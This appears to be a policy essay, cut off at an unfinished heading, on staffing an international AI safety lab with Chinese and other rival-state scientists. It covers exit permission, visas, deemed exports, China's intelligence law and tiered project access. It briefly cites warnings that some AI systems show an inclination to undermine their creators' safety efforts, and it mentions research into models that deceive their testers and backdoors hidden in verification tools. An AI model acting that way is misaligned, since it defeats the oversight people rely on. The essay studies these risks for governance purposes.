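# Admitting Chinese and Other Rival-State Scientists to an International AI Safety Lab

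## What the lab would be, whom it would admit and which permissions they need

An international AI safety lab would be a publicly backed research centre that studies how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. These harms range from AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons to systems that escape human control. The lab's staff would come from many countries, including rival states. The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, so the lab would need scientists from both for both governments to take it seriously. Most of the difficulty lies in bringing those scientists together in one building and letting them do the work.

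A rival state is one whose nationals face extra security checks in a host or partner country because the two governments are strategic competitors. China is the main case here, and Russia and Iran are others.

### What such a lab would do

Evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do, ideally before its public release. The British and American governments already run institutes for this. They test, for example, whether a model has offensive or dual-use abilities in biology or cybersecurity, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) explain in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*.

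Alignment research looks for ways to make an AI system pursue what its developers intend and stay under their control. In July 2025, scientists at a Shanghai meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that brings together mostly Chinese and Western experts, warned that some systems already show the ability and inclination to undermine their creators' safety efforts.

Verification research is the study of how one party can check another's claims about its AI. At the same series' 2024 meeting in Venice, participants asked for more money for this research, so that outsiders could trust the safety claims of developers and states. A mixed staff matters most here, because neither Beijing nor Washington would have much reason to rely on a checking method designed only by the other side's scientists.

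The three fields differ in how much sensitive knowledge they expose. Much alignment work is published in open journals anyway. Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon requires people who can recognize a correct answer, and governments guard the knowledge needed to do that.

### What exists in December 2026

Governments began with national bodies. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in late 2023, and Canada, France and India later assembled theirs from existing institutions. China's self-described counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris AI Action Summit.

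CnAISDA is a coalition of universities such as Tsinghua in Beijing, government-backed research centres, and research groups under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews, found that its main function was to represent China abroad. In mid-2025 they saw few signs that it would test models itself, as the British and American institutes do, although several member institutions run their own tests. Its leaders credibly claim the government's support, but the exact relationship is unclear. A foreign lab could reasonably ask CnAISDA to suggest candidates, but Singer and colleagues report nothing to show that it can authorise their travel.

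Scientists also meet outside government. The International Dialogues have met four times, all outside the United States, near Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in 2025. Each meeting lasted a few days and produced a joint statement. In 2025, researchers from several countries, including China and the United States, agreed on a list of shared research priorities called the Singapore Consensus. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy runs a "track II" dialogue on AI, meaning talks between private experts, with the Brookings Institution in Washington.

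That centre's deputy director, Xiao Qian (2026), proposes a joint technical working group in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. The group would meet regularly to compare testing methods, incident reports and release practices. Xiao also wants meetings in third countries, because opportunities for Chinese and American researchers to deal with each other directly have become "increasingly limited". Participants at the 2025 Shanghai meeting called for an international body to coordinate standards and verification around red lines that no AI may cross.

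China has meanwhile launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. According to Xiao, some in Washington see it as a response to Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on technology supply chains. An institution that one side sees as the other's project is at a disadvantage in hosting joint research.

A lab would need the same scientist for years, with an account on its computers, whereas a working group or a dialogue needs one for a few days.

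### The four permissions

Suppose a Chinese citizen works at an AI company in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek has its headquarters, and studies how models deceive the people who test them. A lab in Europe offers her a two-year post, and she accepts. She does not yet have any of the four permissions she needs.

The Chinese scientist needs permission to leave the country, and her company may have to agree before she can go. Exit control is any rule or practice by which a state or employer makes a citizen's foreign travel depend on approval, including holding people's passports. An exit ban is stricter. It is a formal decision that a named person may not leave the country. Since 15 September 2026, State Council Order No. 841, a regulation, has linked exit bans to technology-transfer violations.

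A Chinese scientist hired by a lab in Europe needs a visa to enter the host country. American visa rules also matter if her team plans to spend a month with a partner in California. Proclamation 10043, a presidential order of 2020, bars certain Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States on student and exchange visas. The stated reason is China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian and military bodies share technology.

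A scientist needs permission to work on the subject, because a state can admit her to the country and still keep her off a project. Officials can screen her by nationality or by institution. Nationality-based screening depends on her passport, so every Chinese citizen faces the same hurdle. Institution-based screening depends on where she has studied or worked, so a degree from a university with defence contracts could count against her, while a colleague in the same Hangzhou office who studied elsewhere passes.

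American law can also restrict what the lab shows her in Europe. It treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. An engineer in Texas who shows a Chinese colleague a controlled file has exported it to China under this rule, even if the file never leaves the room. Related rules apply to American technology abroad, so the European lab could need an American licence before showing her certain material.

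Last, she needs to be able to go home without penalty. No office issues this permission, so she can only guess from how earlier returnees fared and whether her employer and the police are likely to count two years with American colleagues in her favor or question her about them. Americans who work with her have a similar worry. Xiao argues that researchers should not have to fear that good-faith technical discussions will make their later travel or academic exchanges harder.

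The lab grants none of the four permissions. China controls whether she can leave and return, the host government controls entry, and the host government and sometimes Washington control the work. One refusal is enough to stop her. If each permission had, say, an 80 per cent chance and the four were independent, she would obtain them all about 41 per cent of the time. They are not independent, since a government that is relaxed about her leaving will probably be relaxed about her return, but the calculation shows why a lab can fail to fill the post even when each permission is likely.

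### Who could come from China

University scientists are the most visible candidates. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), and his colleague Ya-Qin Zhang helped convene the first International Dialogue. Yang Yaodong heads an alignment laboratory at Peking University. Singer and colleagues point out that academics in China often advise the leadership and bring it policy ideas. A lab that wants influence in Beijing would value that link, but a security officer might count it against them.

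The state-backed institutes do the work closest to the lab's. Shanghai AI Lab built OpenCompass, a widely used platform for testing models, and SALAD-Bench, a set of safety tests that include checking whether a model will help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence runs its own testing platform and co-hosted the International Dialogue in Beijing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank inside the industry ministry, tests models for violent content, gender bias and "appeals for rights" by the AI. The last test may reflect a concern about loss of control.

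*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey that looked for government-linked bodies doing similar work to the British and American institutes, lists all three among the most promising Chinese partners. It rates Peng Cheng Lab as less suitable because of its close links to the Chinese military. Yet Peng Cheng's director, Gao Wen, has spoken out about severe risks from AI accidents. An institution can have both a sincere interest in safety and military ties, so an international lab that selects for that interest will sometimes admit scientists from institutions with military ties.

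CnAISDA's members mostly come from these same universities and institutes, so it adds a mandate to deal with foreigners more than it adds new people. Membership also doesn't rule out military ties. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has an arm that works with the military industry, and Singer and colleagues call the center the most surprising participant. A lab would still have to check the employer of each person CnAISDA put forward.

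Company researchers know the newest models best, but they may be the hardest to get on loan. Beijing pays close attention to them. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was soon invited to meet both the premier and Xi Jinping. The International Dialogues on AI Safety offer weak evidence that company researchers also have difficulty leaving China. The signatories of the Beijing statement in March 2024 included the chief executives of Zhipu AI and RealAI and the head of research at ByteDance. In Venice six months later, the only signatory with a current post at a Chinese AI company was Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, who is also a Tsinghua professor. But the numbers are tiny, and the choice of guests may explain the difference equally well.

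Chinese nationals already abroad are the easiest to recruit. A doctoral student in Zurich or a postdoctoral researcher in Toronto has already left China and holds a foreign visa. Nationality-based screening still applies to them in full. Institution-based screening may be more lenient if their recent record is foreign, although they would still have to list a first degree from China. Whether they can return to China safely also remains a question, and it becomes pressing when they first visit their parents. A lab that recruited only from this group would have Chinese staff quickly, but it would have much weaker ties to the people who build and regulate AI in China, and those ties are a large part of the reason for admitting Chinese scientists.

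### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December, and AI came up each time. After the May meeting in Beijing, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Their previous official talks on AI had taken place two years earlier.

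China and the United States agreed on a form for the dialogue at the September summit in Washington. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) has one item on AI, which sets up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House described the same dialogue and channel, but called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", in a passage that appears in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). Neither the Chinese item nor the White House passage mentions exchanges of scientists.

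The closest Chinese counterpart concerns students. In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi spoke of inviting 100,000 young Americans to China for exchange and study over five years. They would travel in the opposite direction from the Hangzhou researcher and for different purposes.

On the American side, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closest. In a speech before the November summit, he said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The lab would work on the same subject, but officials can exchange testing practices by document or video call, and Bessent promised no visas or research posts.

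Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. The Chinese account contains nothing about scientists.

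The American account of the AI talks came largely from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included that understanding. Bessent's reported remarks do not mention scientific exchange. The same week, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. A lab in a third country that planned to give Chinese staff time on American chips would have to study those rules closely.

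In his APEC remarks, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he added that the technology had "some bad elements" and needed watching. How much this hurts a joint lab depends on what powers the lab would have. A centre that tested models and published its methods would not regulate anyone, and Bessent's interest in shared testing practice could even help it. A centre that certified whether companies had kept to international red lines, as the Shanghai scientists wanted, would look much like the regulation Trump rejected.

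## Deciding whether to admit them, and to what work

Before the researcher from Hangzhou applies for a visa, a lab that wants her must decide whether her presence is worth the risk and which projects she would join.

### Why a lab would want them

Supporters of admission argue that some dangers from AI cross borders, so neither the United States nor China can handle them alone. They add that each government will act on a finding only if it trusts the people who produced it, and that many of the people who could produce such findings are Chinese.

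Few people dispute that the dangers cross borders. An AI system that helps someone engineer a pathogen or break into a hospital network endangers people far from the company that trained it. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, is particularly concerned about cyberattacks and biology. Xiao adds a danger specific to rivals, that one government could mistake a malfunction in the other's system for a deliberate attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, collected similar statements by Chinese officials in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In one of them, from 2023, China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that mankind must keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI was looking for encouraging statements, so its collection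 shows only that Chinese officials are willing to make them in public.

A sceptic can accept all this and still see no need for a mixed staff, because rivals can sometimes share safety technology without one. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, without first building a joint laboratory. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) recounts the episode and explains that sharing worked because the early devices were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets. Soviet engineers could also judge the devices for themselves. A claim that a Chinese or American model is dangerous or safe is harder to judge from outside, so the argument from trust applies to such claims.

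Suppose the two governments agree to cap the computing power a company may use to train a model, and an instrument in each data centre reports the amount used. If only Americans built the instrument, Chinese officials would wonder what else it reports. Bucknall and colleagues expect joint development to raise confidence in such mechanisms, and they favour cooperation that starts as low in the technical stack as possible. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked together on nuclear verification methods in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped advance arms control agreements.

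However, scientists can settle most doubts about a stranger's ordinary paper by repeating the published experiment. Replication helps less with a monitoring instrument, where the worry is that somebody hid something in it, and engineers who took part in every design decision are better placed to find it. The argument from trust is therefore strong for verification research and fairly weak for alignment research that the lab would publish anyway. It also favours admitting scientists whose judgement Beijing already respects.

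The evidence on talent is indirect. American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety. Chinese research groups have also changed the field. In 2015 a team led by Kaiming He at Microsoft Research Asia introduced deep residual networks, which made much deeper neural networks practical to train.

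Most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author, so American safety research can evidently proceed without Chinese institutions. But this count classifies authors by where they work, so a Chinese doctoral student at Stanford counts as American. The talent argument is therefore a strong reason not to bar Chinese citizens. It is a much weaker reason to recruit inside China, because the lab could find Chinese staff in Zurich or Toronto. Only the trust argument justifies the trouble of getting someone out of China.

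### Why a lab might refuse them

Opponents' first worry is that safety work also makes AI more capable. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. This makes the model less likely to produce harmful text but also more useful, so a rival who learns to do it better can build more capable models as well as safer ones.

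Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, considered the same problem for short meetings between Chinese and Western experts. They warned that if participants passed on technical know-how, employers might stop letting their staff attend, the most advanced developers might move faster and leave less time for safety preparations, and more groups, some of them reckless, might acquire powerful systems. They suggest asking participants not to share technical specifics and to keep the discussion conceptual. That can work for a short meeting, but a lab that kept to conceptual questions for two years would accomplish little.

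Chinese companies already build strong models and read the same journals as everyone else, so a few Chinese scientists in a European lab would add almost nothing to what China knows of published work. But a scientist also learns things that nobody writes down, such as which approaches failed and which settings finally worked, and takes that knowledge home. A lab that trains frontier models (the most capable ones) has a great deal of this knowledge, far more than one that studies publicly available models.

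The second worry is about secrets unrelated to AI itself. To estimate how badly an AI-assisted attack could damage a country's power grid, researchers need to know how the grid works and where it is weak. Tests of a model's advice on weapons raise the same difficulty, since the testers need to know the right answers. The lab could avoid the problem by testing only for less sensitive faults, such as false or biased content, but it would then have to drop cyberattacks and biology, the two dangers Xiao uses to argue for cooperation. The subjects that most justify a joint lab are also the hardest to share, and staffing rules can't entirely resolve that conflict.

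Lastly, a colleague could do deliberate harm. Bucknall and colleagues mention a partner who inserts a backdoor (a hidden way into a system) or misuses shared computers. Someone of any nationality could do this out of resentment or because of debts, and a lab that watches only its Chinese staff will miss the others. Opponents answer that Chinese citizens are different because Chinese law obliges them to help their country's intelligence services.

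### What China's National Intelligence Law requires

The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn of it (Article 7). Intelligence agencies may require citizens to help (Article 14) and may operate abroad as well as at home (Article 10). Anyone who obstructs them risks a warning, dismissal or up to fifteen days in detention, and prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime (Article 28). The law took effect on 28 June 2017, and China amended it in 2018.

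Scholars disagree about how much China's National Intelligence Law demands. Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist on Chinese policing and internal security, reads it broadly. The Counterespionage Law of 2014 obliged organisations to prevent and stop spying against China. In *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, Tanner (2017) argues that the newer law turns this duty to defend into a duty to help gather intelligence. He notes that it does not define "intelligence", includes no explicit right to refuse, and does not distinguish between obstructing an agent and merely failing to help one.

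Gu Bin, a Chinese law professor, argues that Article 7 does not authorise pre-emptive spying, because national intelligence work must be defensive. Other articles give him some support. Article 11 directs the agencies to collect information about foreign activities that endanger China's security, Article 8 requires them to respect human rights, and Article 19 forbids them to exceed their powers. A critic in The Diplomat (2019) replied that Gu had conceded the duty and was disputing only when the spying may begin. Gu's reading gives a lab limited reassurance, because Chinese officials decide what endangers China's security, and they might well include a foreign team that looks for weaknesses in Chinese AI models.

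It is also unclear how far the law applies to Chinese citizens abroad. *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), by the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, notes that China's Cyber Security Law applies expressly within Chinese territory, whereas the intelligence law has no such limit, and that international law lets a state regulate its own nationals overseas. On a literal reading, then, the duty covers a Chinese citizen in Geneva, though she might break Swiss law by fulfilling it. The firm worked from an English translation and said it was not interpreting the law as a Chinese court would. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) gave a narrower example in a notice about several Chinese security laws, warning that they may compel Chinese nationals who work for American companies in China to assist Chinese intelligence.

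China's 2017 intelligence law may have changed less than its critics suppose. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by Canada's intelligence service, describes the law as a codification of existing practice with some new principles. Hanna Carlsson, a Swedish analyst of China, similarly argues in *Kinas underrättelselag* (China's intelligence law, 2025) that Chinese citizens could hardly refuse the authorities before 2017 either, because the party-state's power never depended on a statute. She adds that officials can pressure people of any nationality through relatives or property in China. A naturalised Canadian with parents in Chengdu may therefore be easier to pressure than a Chinese citizen whose whole family has moved to Toronto.

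Some commentators go well beyond the text of Article 7. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece, opens by claiming that the Communist Party had announced it would compel its citizens to steal secrets from the rest of the world. Article 7 does not mention theft. The piece is more persuasive when it argues that the law led foreign targets of Chinese espionage to scrutinise all Chinese citizens.

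The lab therefore cannot rely on Chinese staff to report an approach from an intelligence officer. Article 7 obliges them to keep such an approach secret, and Article 29 provides for detention of people who leak secrets of intelligence work. Requiring such reports would force a scientist to choose between keeping her job and returning home safely, and honest people would have the most to lose. The lab should also assume that Chinese officials may question her when she goes home and that she may have to answer. It can then judge each project by whether it could tolerate Beijing knowing everything she saw there, as it could for much safety research.

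### Which research rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues have studied that question most systematically. Their group included researchers from Oxford, the American think tank RAND and Mila, the Quebec AI institute. In April 2025 they assessed four areas of AI safety research against four risks that rival governments might cite as reasons not to cooperate.

The four areas are verification, evaluation, protocols (written procedures and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident), and infrastructure (shared computers and software tools). The table summarizes the group's reasoning.

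| Area | Pushes AI forward generally | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Unlikely when the method only confirms a claim | Avoidable if partners check facts that all of them already know | Inspectors could learn about chips or a data centre's security | A partner could hide a backdoor and fake compliance |
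| Protocols | Unlikely, since they record existing knowledge | Minimal | Avoidable if partners leave out security detail | No access to AI systems, though states may bend standards to their interests |
| Infrastructure | Possible, since general tools also serve capability research | Less likely, since partners can see how others use a shared system | Possible where it builds on national systems | Computers invite misuse and partners could tamper with them |
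| Evaluations | Mostly indirect, as developers chase high scores | Serious where partners share ways to draw out a model's full ability | Serious for cyberattack tests, slight for tests of bias | Slight for shared question sets, greater for joint testing |

They conclude that rivals can work together more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. They do not advise governments to avoid the harder two, since parts of each are safer. Software for running tests, such as Britain's Inspect, reveals little about the models or the country that uses it. Joint work on test reliability, such as how to detect whether a model saw the questions during training, is also less sensitive.

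Someone who learns to measure a model's full ability has partly learned how to raise it. This problem with evaluations is clearest in elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best. Researchers found that models solved many problems far better when told to think step by step. Testers need such techniques to avoid underrating dangerous models, but developers can build this one into their products, and some have. A good test of a dangerous skill also gives a hostile developer a target to work toward.

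Work on protocols carries a political risk. Governments and companies often use standard-setting to advance their own interests. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese actors secured favourable international telecommunications standards and then enforced them on foreign companies in China, though they consider such misuse the exception. Verification tools could contain hidden backdoors, so they propose developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws.

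The paper's judgements are qualitative and leave out the benefits of cooperation in each area. It defines cooperation to include both joint work and parallel work towards a common goal, so a favourable verdict on an area does not necessarily support bringing scientists together in one building. Officials can write a protocol by email, for example, and meet twice a year to settle the wording. The case for resident scientists from both countries is stronger in verification, where trust depends on having helped to build the tool. The paper also does not assess interpretability, an obvious candidate for a joint lab.

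### A joint lab that builds frontier models

Goldstein and Salib (2025) make a far more ambitious proposal in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, published on the legal site Lawfare. They want the U.S. and Chinese governments to create the world's best AI developer together, perhaps by merging two leading companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek.

They argue that a race is dangerous because, if AI promises decisive military power, the country that falls behind has reason to attack before its rival gets there. They think disarmament will not work because the same models that threaten an enemy also cure diseases and create wealth, and no country will give that up. But software costs nothing to copy. If each country always had the other's best model, neither could dominate, and neither would have a reason to race.

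A simple promise to share would fail, since either country could build a better model in secret. With a joint lab, both countries know they have the best model as long as the lab stays ahead of every other developer. The governments would put their AI investment into the lab and pay the highest salaries. The lab would train one base model and adapt it into a Chinese and an American version. Each country would also get roughly half of the computing power to run them, because a model is of little use without the chips to run it.

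The plan by design carries the first two of the four risks that Bucknall and colleagues name, since its staff would advance AI and help the rival. Goldstein and Salib welcome leaks between the two countries' researchers, which a security officer would try to stop. Their reasoning is consistent, since they think the leading country gains little from a lead that might provoke a war. A government that believes it can win the race safely will not accept that premise.

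The credibility problem also returns, because the lab guarantees equality only while neither government runs a better one in secret. A government with a secret lab would have good reason to send the joint lab its second-best people. Each country would need a way to check the other's data centres, which verification research aims to provide but cannot yet provide reliably. The equal split of computing power would also meet resistance. As Bucknall and colleagues note, American export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips to protect an American lead in AI. Giving China half the computing power for a joint frontier model would defeat that purpose.

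A safety lab doesn't require either government to give up a lead, and its scientists can do useful work without the newest models. That makes it much easier to staff, though it would do less to slow an AI race.

### Three projects and the screening they need

How much screening a lab needs depends more on its research agenda than on its personnel policy. The Hangzhou researcher could face light checks on one project and be barred from another, even though her passport and employer are the same.

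A team designing a verification protocol for large training runs has to decide which records a data centre keeps, what inspectors may read and what happens if the readings conflict. Most of this work draws on published chip specifications, and the team can practise on the lab's own small test facility. The sensitive details concern real data centres and the internal design of real chips. Some proposed mechanisms don't depend on the chip's design, and the lab could prefer those. A check of each scientist's identity, employer and past affiliations would be enough for most of the work. The code needs closer scrutiny than the people, and engineers from both countries should read every line.

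Interpretability researchers look inside a model to find out how it produces its answers. They can do this with open-weight models such as DeepSeek's R1, for which anyone can download the numbers the model learned in training. The Hangzhou researcher could study such a model in her own flat, so the lab gives away nothing by letting her study it in Europe. Findings might still help developers build better models, but if the lab publishes them, everyone gets them at the same time. The computers are a bigger concern than the science. A large cluster of American chips is valuable to anyone who wants to train a model, so the lab should limit and record what each person runs on it.

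Dangerous-capability tests on unreleased models carry all of the risks in the table at once. A tester tries to get a new model to plan a cyberattack or explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, then judges whether the answer would work. She needs access to a company's most valuable product, the techniques for eliciting such answers, and the correct answers to questions that governments don't want anyone to be able to answer. An American developer would have to agree to her presence, and the deemed-export rule could require a licence. Britain and the United States have tested unreleased models together, but they are close allies and used their own government institutes.

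Neither government seems likely to let the other's nationals join such a test soon. Beijing would presumably object just as strongly to an American examining an unreleased Chinese model. The two countries could instead agree on a method, each test its own models with it, and compare how the method performed. Each would need some trust in the other's honesty, though better verification tools might one day remove that need.

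### Access rules inside the lab

These differences suggest that the lab should grant access by project, in three tiers. The open tier would cover verification protocols and interpretability research on open-weight models. Any scientist could join after the usual checks, and the lab would publish the results. In the restricted tier, staff would handle prototypes of verification hardware, run the computing cluster or work with methods the lab has not yet published. The lab would vet each of them individually, log their access and require a second person from another country to approve changes. The closed tier would cover unreleased models and hazardous test questions, and would admit only people whom the host government has cleared and the developer has accepted.

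Tiers work only if they are kept separate. If all three share one network, a lapse in the open tier exposes the closed one, and the security service will soon want to vet everybody to the highest standard. Separate computers and locked rooms solve most of that, but not the resentment of a Chinese scientist barred from rooms her British colleague can enter, or Beijing's likely complaint that its people are second-class members. It may be best to leave the closed tier out of the lab. National institutes already do that work, and the lab could publish testing methods for them to use.

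For the restricted tier, the lab has to choose between vetting by nationality and vetting by institution. Vetting by nationality is quick and leaves little room for argument, but it is crude, since it treats a woman who left China at sixteen the same as a recent graduate of a military university. If Carlsson is right that pressure works through family and property, it also misses people who changed citizenship but still have relatives or property in their country of origin. Vetting by institution is more closely connected to the risk, because it considers where a person learned her skills and who might expect a favour in return. However, military-civil fusion blurs the line between civilian and military research, and a good scientist may have had no better university to choose from. I would still prefer vetting by institution, provided that someone reads each file and can make exceptions.

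Universities in many countries already ask researchers to check sanctions lists, export controls and a partner's military links. Bucknall and colleagues find that few of these tools take account of the particular technology, so a researcher who follows them all may still not know whether a given safety project is risky. The lab could write a one-page assessment of each project, based on the four risks they identify, before advertising any post. Applicants would then know which checks to expect, and the lab would not have to invent a reason for refusing a particular person.

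Publishing by default makes vetting matter less, because a spy gains little from a result that the lab will post online next month. It also lets scientists in both countries check the work. Some results will be too dangerous to release, such as a working method for removing a model's safeguards. The lab should write down these exceptions in advance and let a panel from several countries apply them. If the host government alone could stop publication, Chinese members would suspect that it was keeping the useful findings for itself.

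### What discrimination law permits

Local discrimination law limits which vetting rules a host can use. In Britain the Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race, so rejecting a scientist because of her Chinese passport is direct discrimination, and general unease about China is no defence. The Act's exceptions include acts that other legislation requires and proportionate measures to safeguard national security. Vetting applicants by institution may count as indirect discrimination because it affects Chinese applicants more than others, but an employer can defend it as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim.

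American law gives employers more freedom to consider citizenship. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by national origin, and in 1973 the Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* that this ban does not in itself cover citizenship. An employer still may not use citizenship as a pretext to exclude people of Chinese origin. A separate immigration statute restricts discrimination by citizenship status, but it mainly protects citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, so it gives little protection to a researcher on a temporary visa.

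The European Union's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 covers discrimination by racial or ethnic origin but not differences of treatment based on nationality. National law and human rights treaties may be stricter. The Dutch government barred Iranian nationals from certain nuclear courses and sites to carry out UN sanctions, and in 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld a ruling that this was unlawful discrimination. A lab in the Netherlands that closed a project to every Iranian or Chinese citizen would need to justify the rule with more than nationality.

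A lab that governments create by treaty would usually have immunity from employment suits in local courts and would write its own staff rules. Its member governments could then reserve posts for Chinese and American scientists to keep a balance, or close a project to both.

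## Getting China's permission to leave

The researcher from Hangzhou now has an offer and a project in the lab's open tier, and must find out whether she is allowed to leave China for two years. Most Chinese citizens can go abroad with a passport and a visa. Someone who works on advanced AI may also need her employer's agreement and, since 2026, the government's approval. Separately, the government can impose an exit ban, which border officers enforce.

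China's rules on exit bans are public, but most of what outsiders know about its approval system for AI staff comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously.

### Employers that hold passports

China's state-owned enterprises hold the passports of their senior executives and Communist Party officials, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a May 2026 Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. An executive who wants to attend a conference abroad has to ask for their passport back, and the enterprise can refuse. Beijing has also restricted travel by prominent university researchers and nuclear scientists for years.

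The rules for people on the public payroll depend on the job. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain that "public officials" include people who manage publicly funded universities and research institutes. The director of a university's AI institute would probably qualify. Song and Guan advise such people to check the rules on registration, handing in travel documents and getting the organisation's approval before even a private trip. A postdoctoral researcher at the same institute probably isn't an official, though the university may have its own travel rules.

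Song and Guan consider a missing approval or an unreturned passport generally an internal matter between the employee and the organisation. It does not by itself give border officers a reason to stop anyone. However, a traveller whose employer is holding her passport still cannot leave without it.

Private AI companies took up the practice later, and reports differ on when. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* (May 2026) dates the first publicly reported case to March, when DeepSeek staff began handing in passports shortly after the company released its R1 model. It also dates the start of the controls to "earlier this year", which would mean March 2026, but R1 came out in January 2025. The Next Web links the DeepSeek case to a Wall Street Journal report about travel to the United States, and Bloomberg dates that report to 2025. DeepSeek therefore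 almost certainly began holding passports in March 2025, more than a year before the wider curbs.

DeepSeek's staff and others were told the reason was that their work might expose them to state or commercial secrets. Some employers presented the arrangement as company policy and others as government guidance, and The Next Web considers the line between the two blurred. It also cites Bloomberg as reporting that researchers at other private firms were handing in their passports. But the Bloomberg article, as published in The Straits Times, describes a requirement to get approval and mentions held passports only at state-owned enterprises. The evidence that passports are held at DeepSeek is therefore stronger than the evidence that the practice has spread, and a lab would have to ask each candidate who holds their passport.

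### From advice to approval

In 2025 the Chinese authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States but did not ban the trips, the Wall Street Journal reported. The Next Web lists three fears behind the advice: that travellers would leak technical information, that American companies would acquire valuable intellectual property, and that the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Such advice would not stop the Hangzhou researcher from moving to Geneva, but it would discourage her from spending her planned month with a partner in California.

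Some engineers at private companies also had to report foreign trips to the authorities, but they did not necessarily have to wait for an answer. In 2026, government agencies began requiring certain people in advanced AI at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before any overseas trip, Bloomberg reported in May. The people officials had notified included founders, researchers and executives.

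Officials choose whom to put on the list mainly by how important they judge each person to be to the country, and less by seniority or employer. A foreign lab therefore can't tell from a job title whether someone is on it. A specialist in training methods at a small company may need permission to travel when a head of marketing at a famous one does not. Bloomberg's sources also did not know how far down the ranks the duty would reach. An official might see the Hangzhou researcher's work on how models deceive their testers as harmless, or as giving her knowledge of her company's best model.

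In September 2026 the curbs reached the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now need approval even for short trips, according to the Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), also a Bloomberg report. Bloomberg's sources did not know whether this applied to the families of everyone on the list, but they expected officials to add more names over time. A two-year post is hard to accept without a spouse and child, so a lab that recruits a senior person may need approval for all three.

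Both reports rely on unnamed sources. China's industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions about either, and DeepSeek and Alibaba did not comment on the first. Other accounts, including The Next Web's, repeat Bloomberg's reporting and add no independent confirmation. Still, the two reports are consistent with each other and with the passport holding and travel advice that came before them, so a lab would be unwise to plan as if they were wrong.

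Bloomberg also notes that the policy may push ambitious engineers to choose early in their careers between staying in China and going abroad. If they do, a lab will get more Chinese applicants who left before anyone considered them important, and fewer who have built a leading model.

### Order No. 841, article by article

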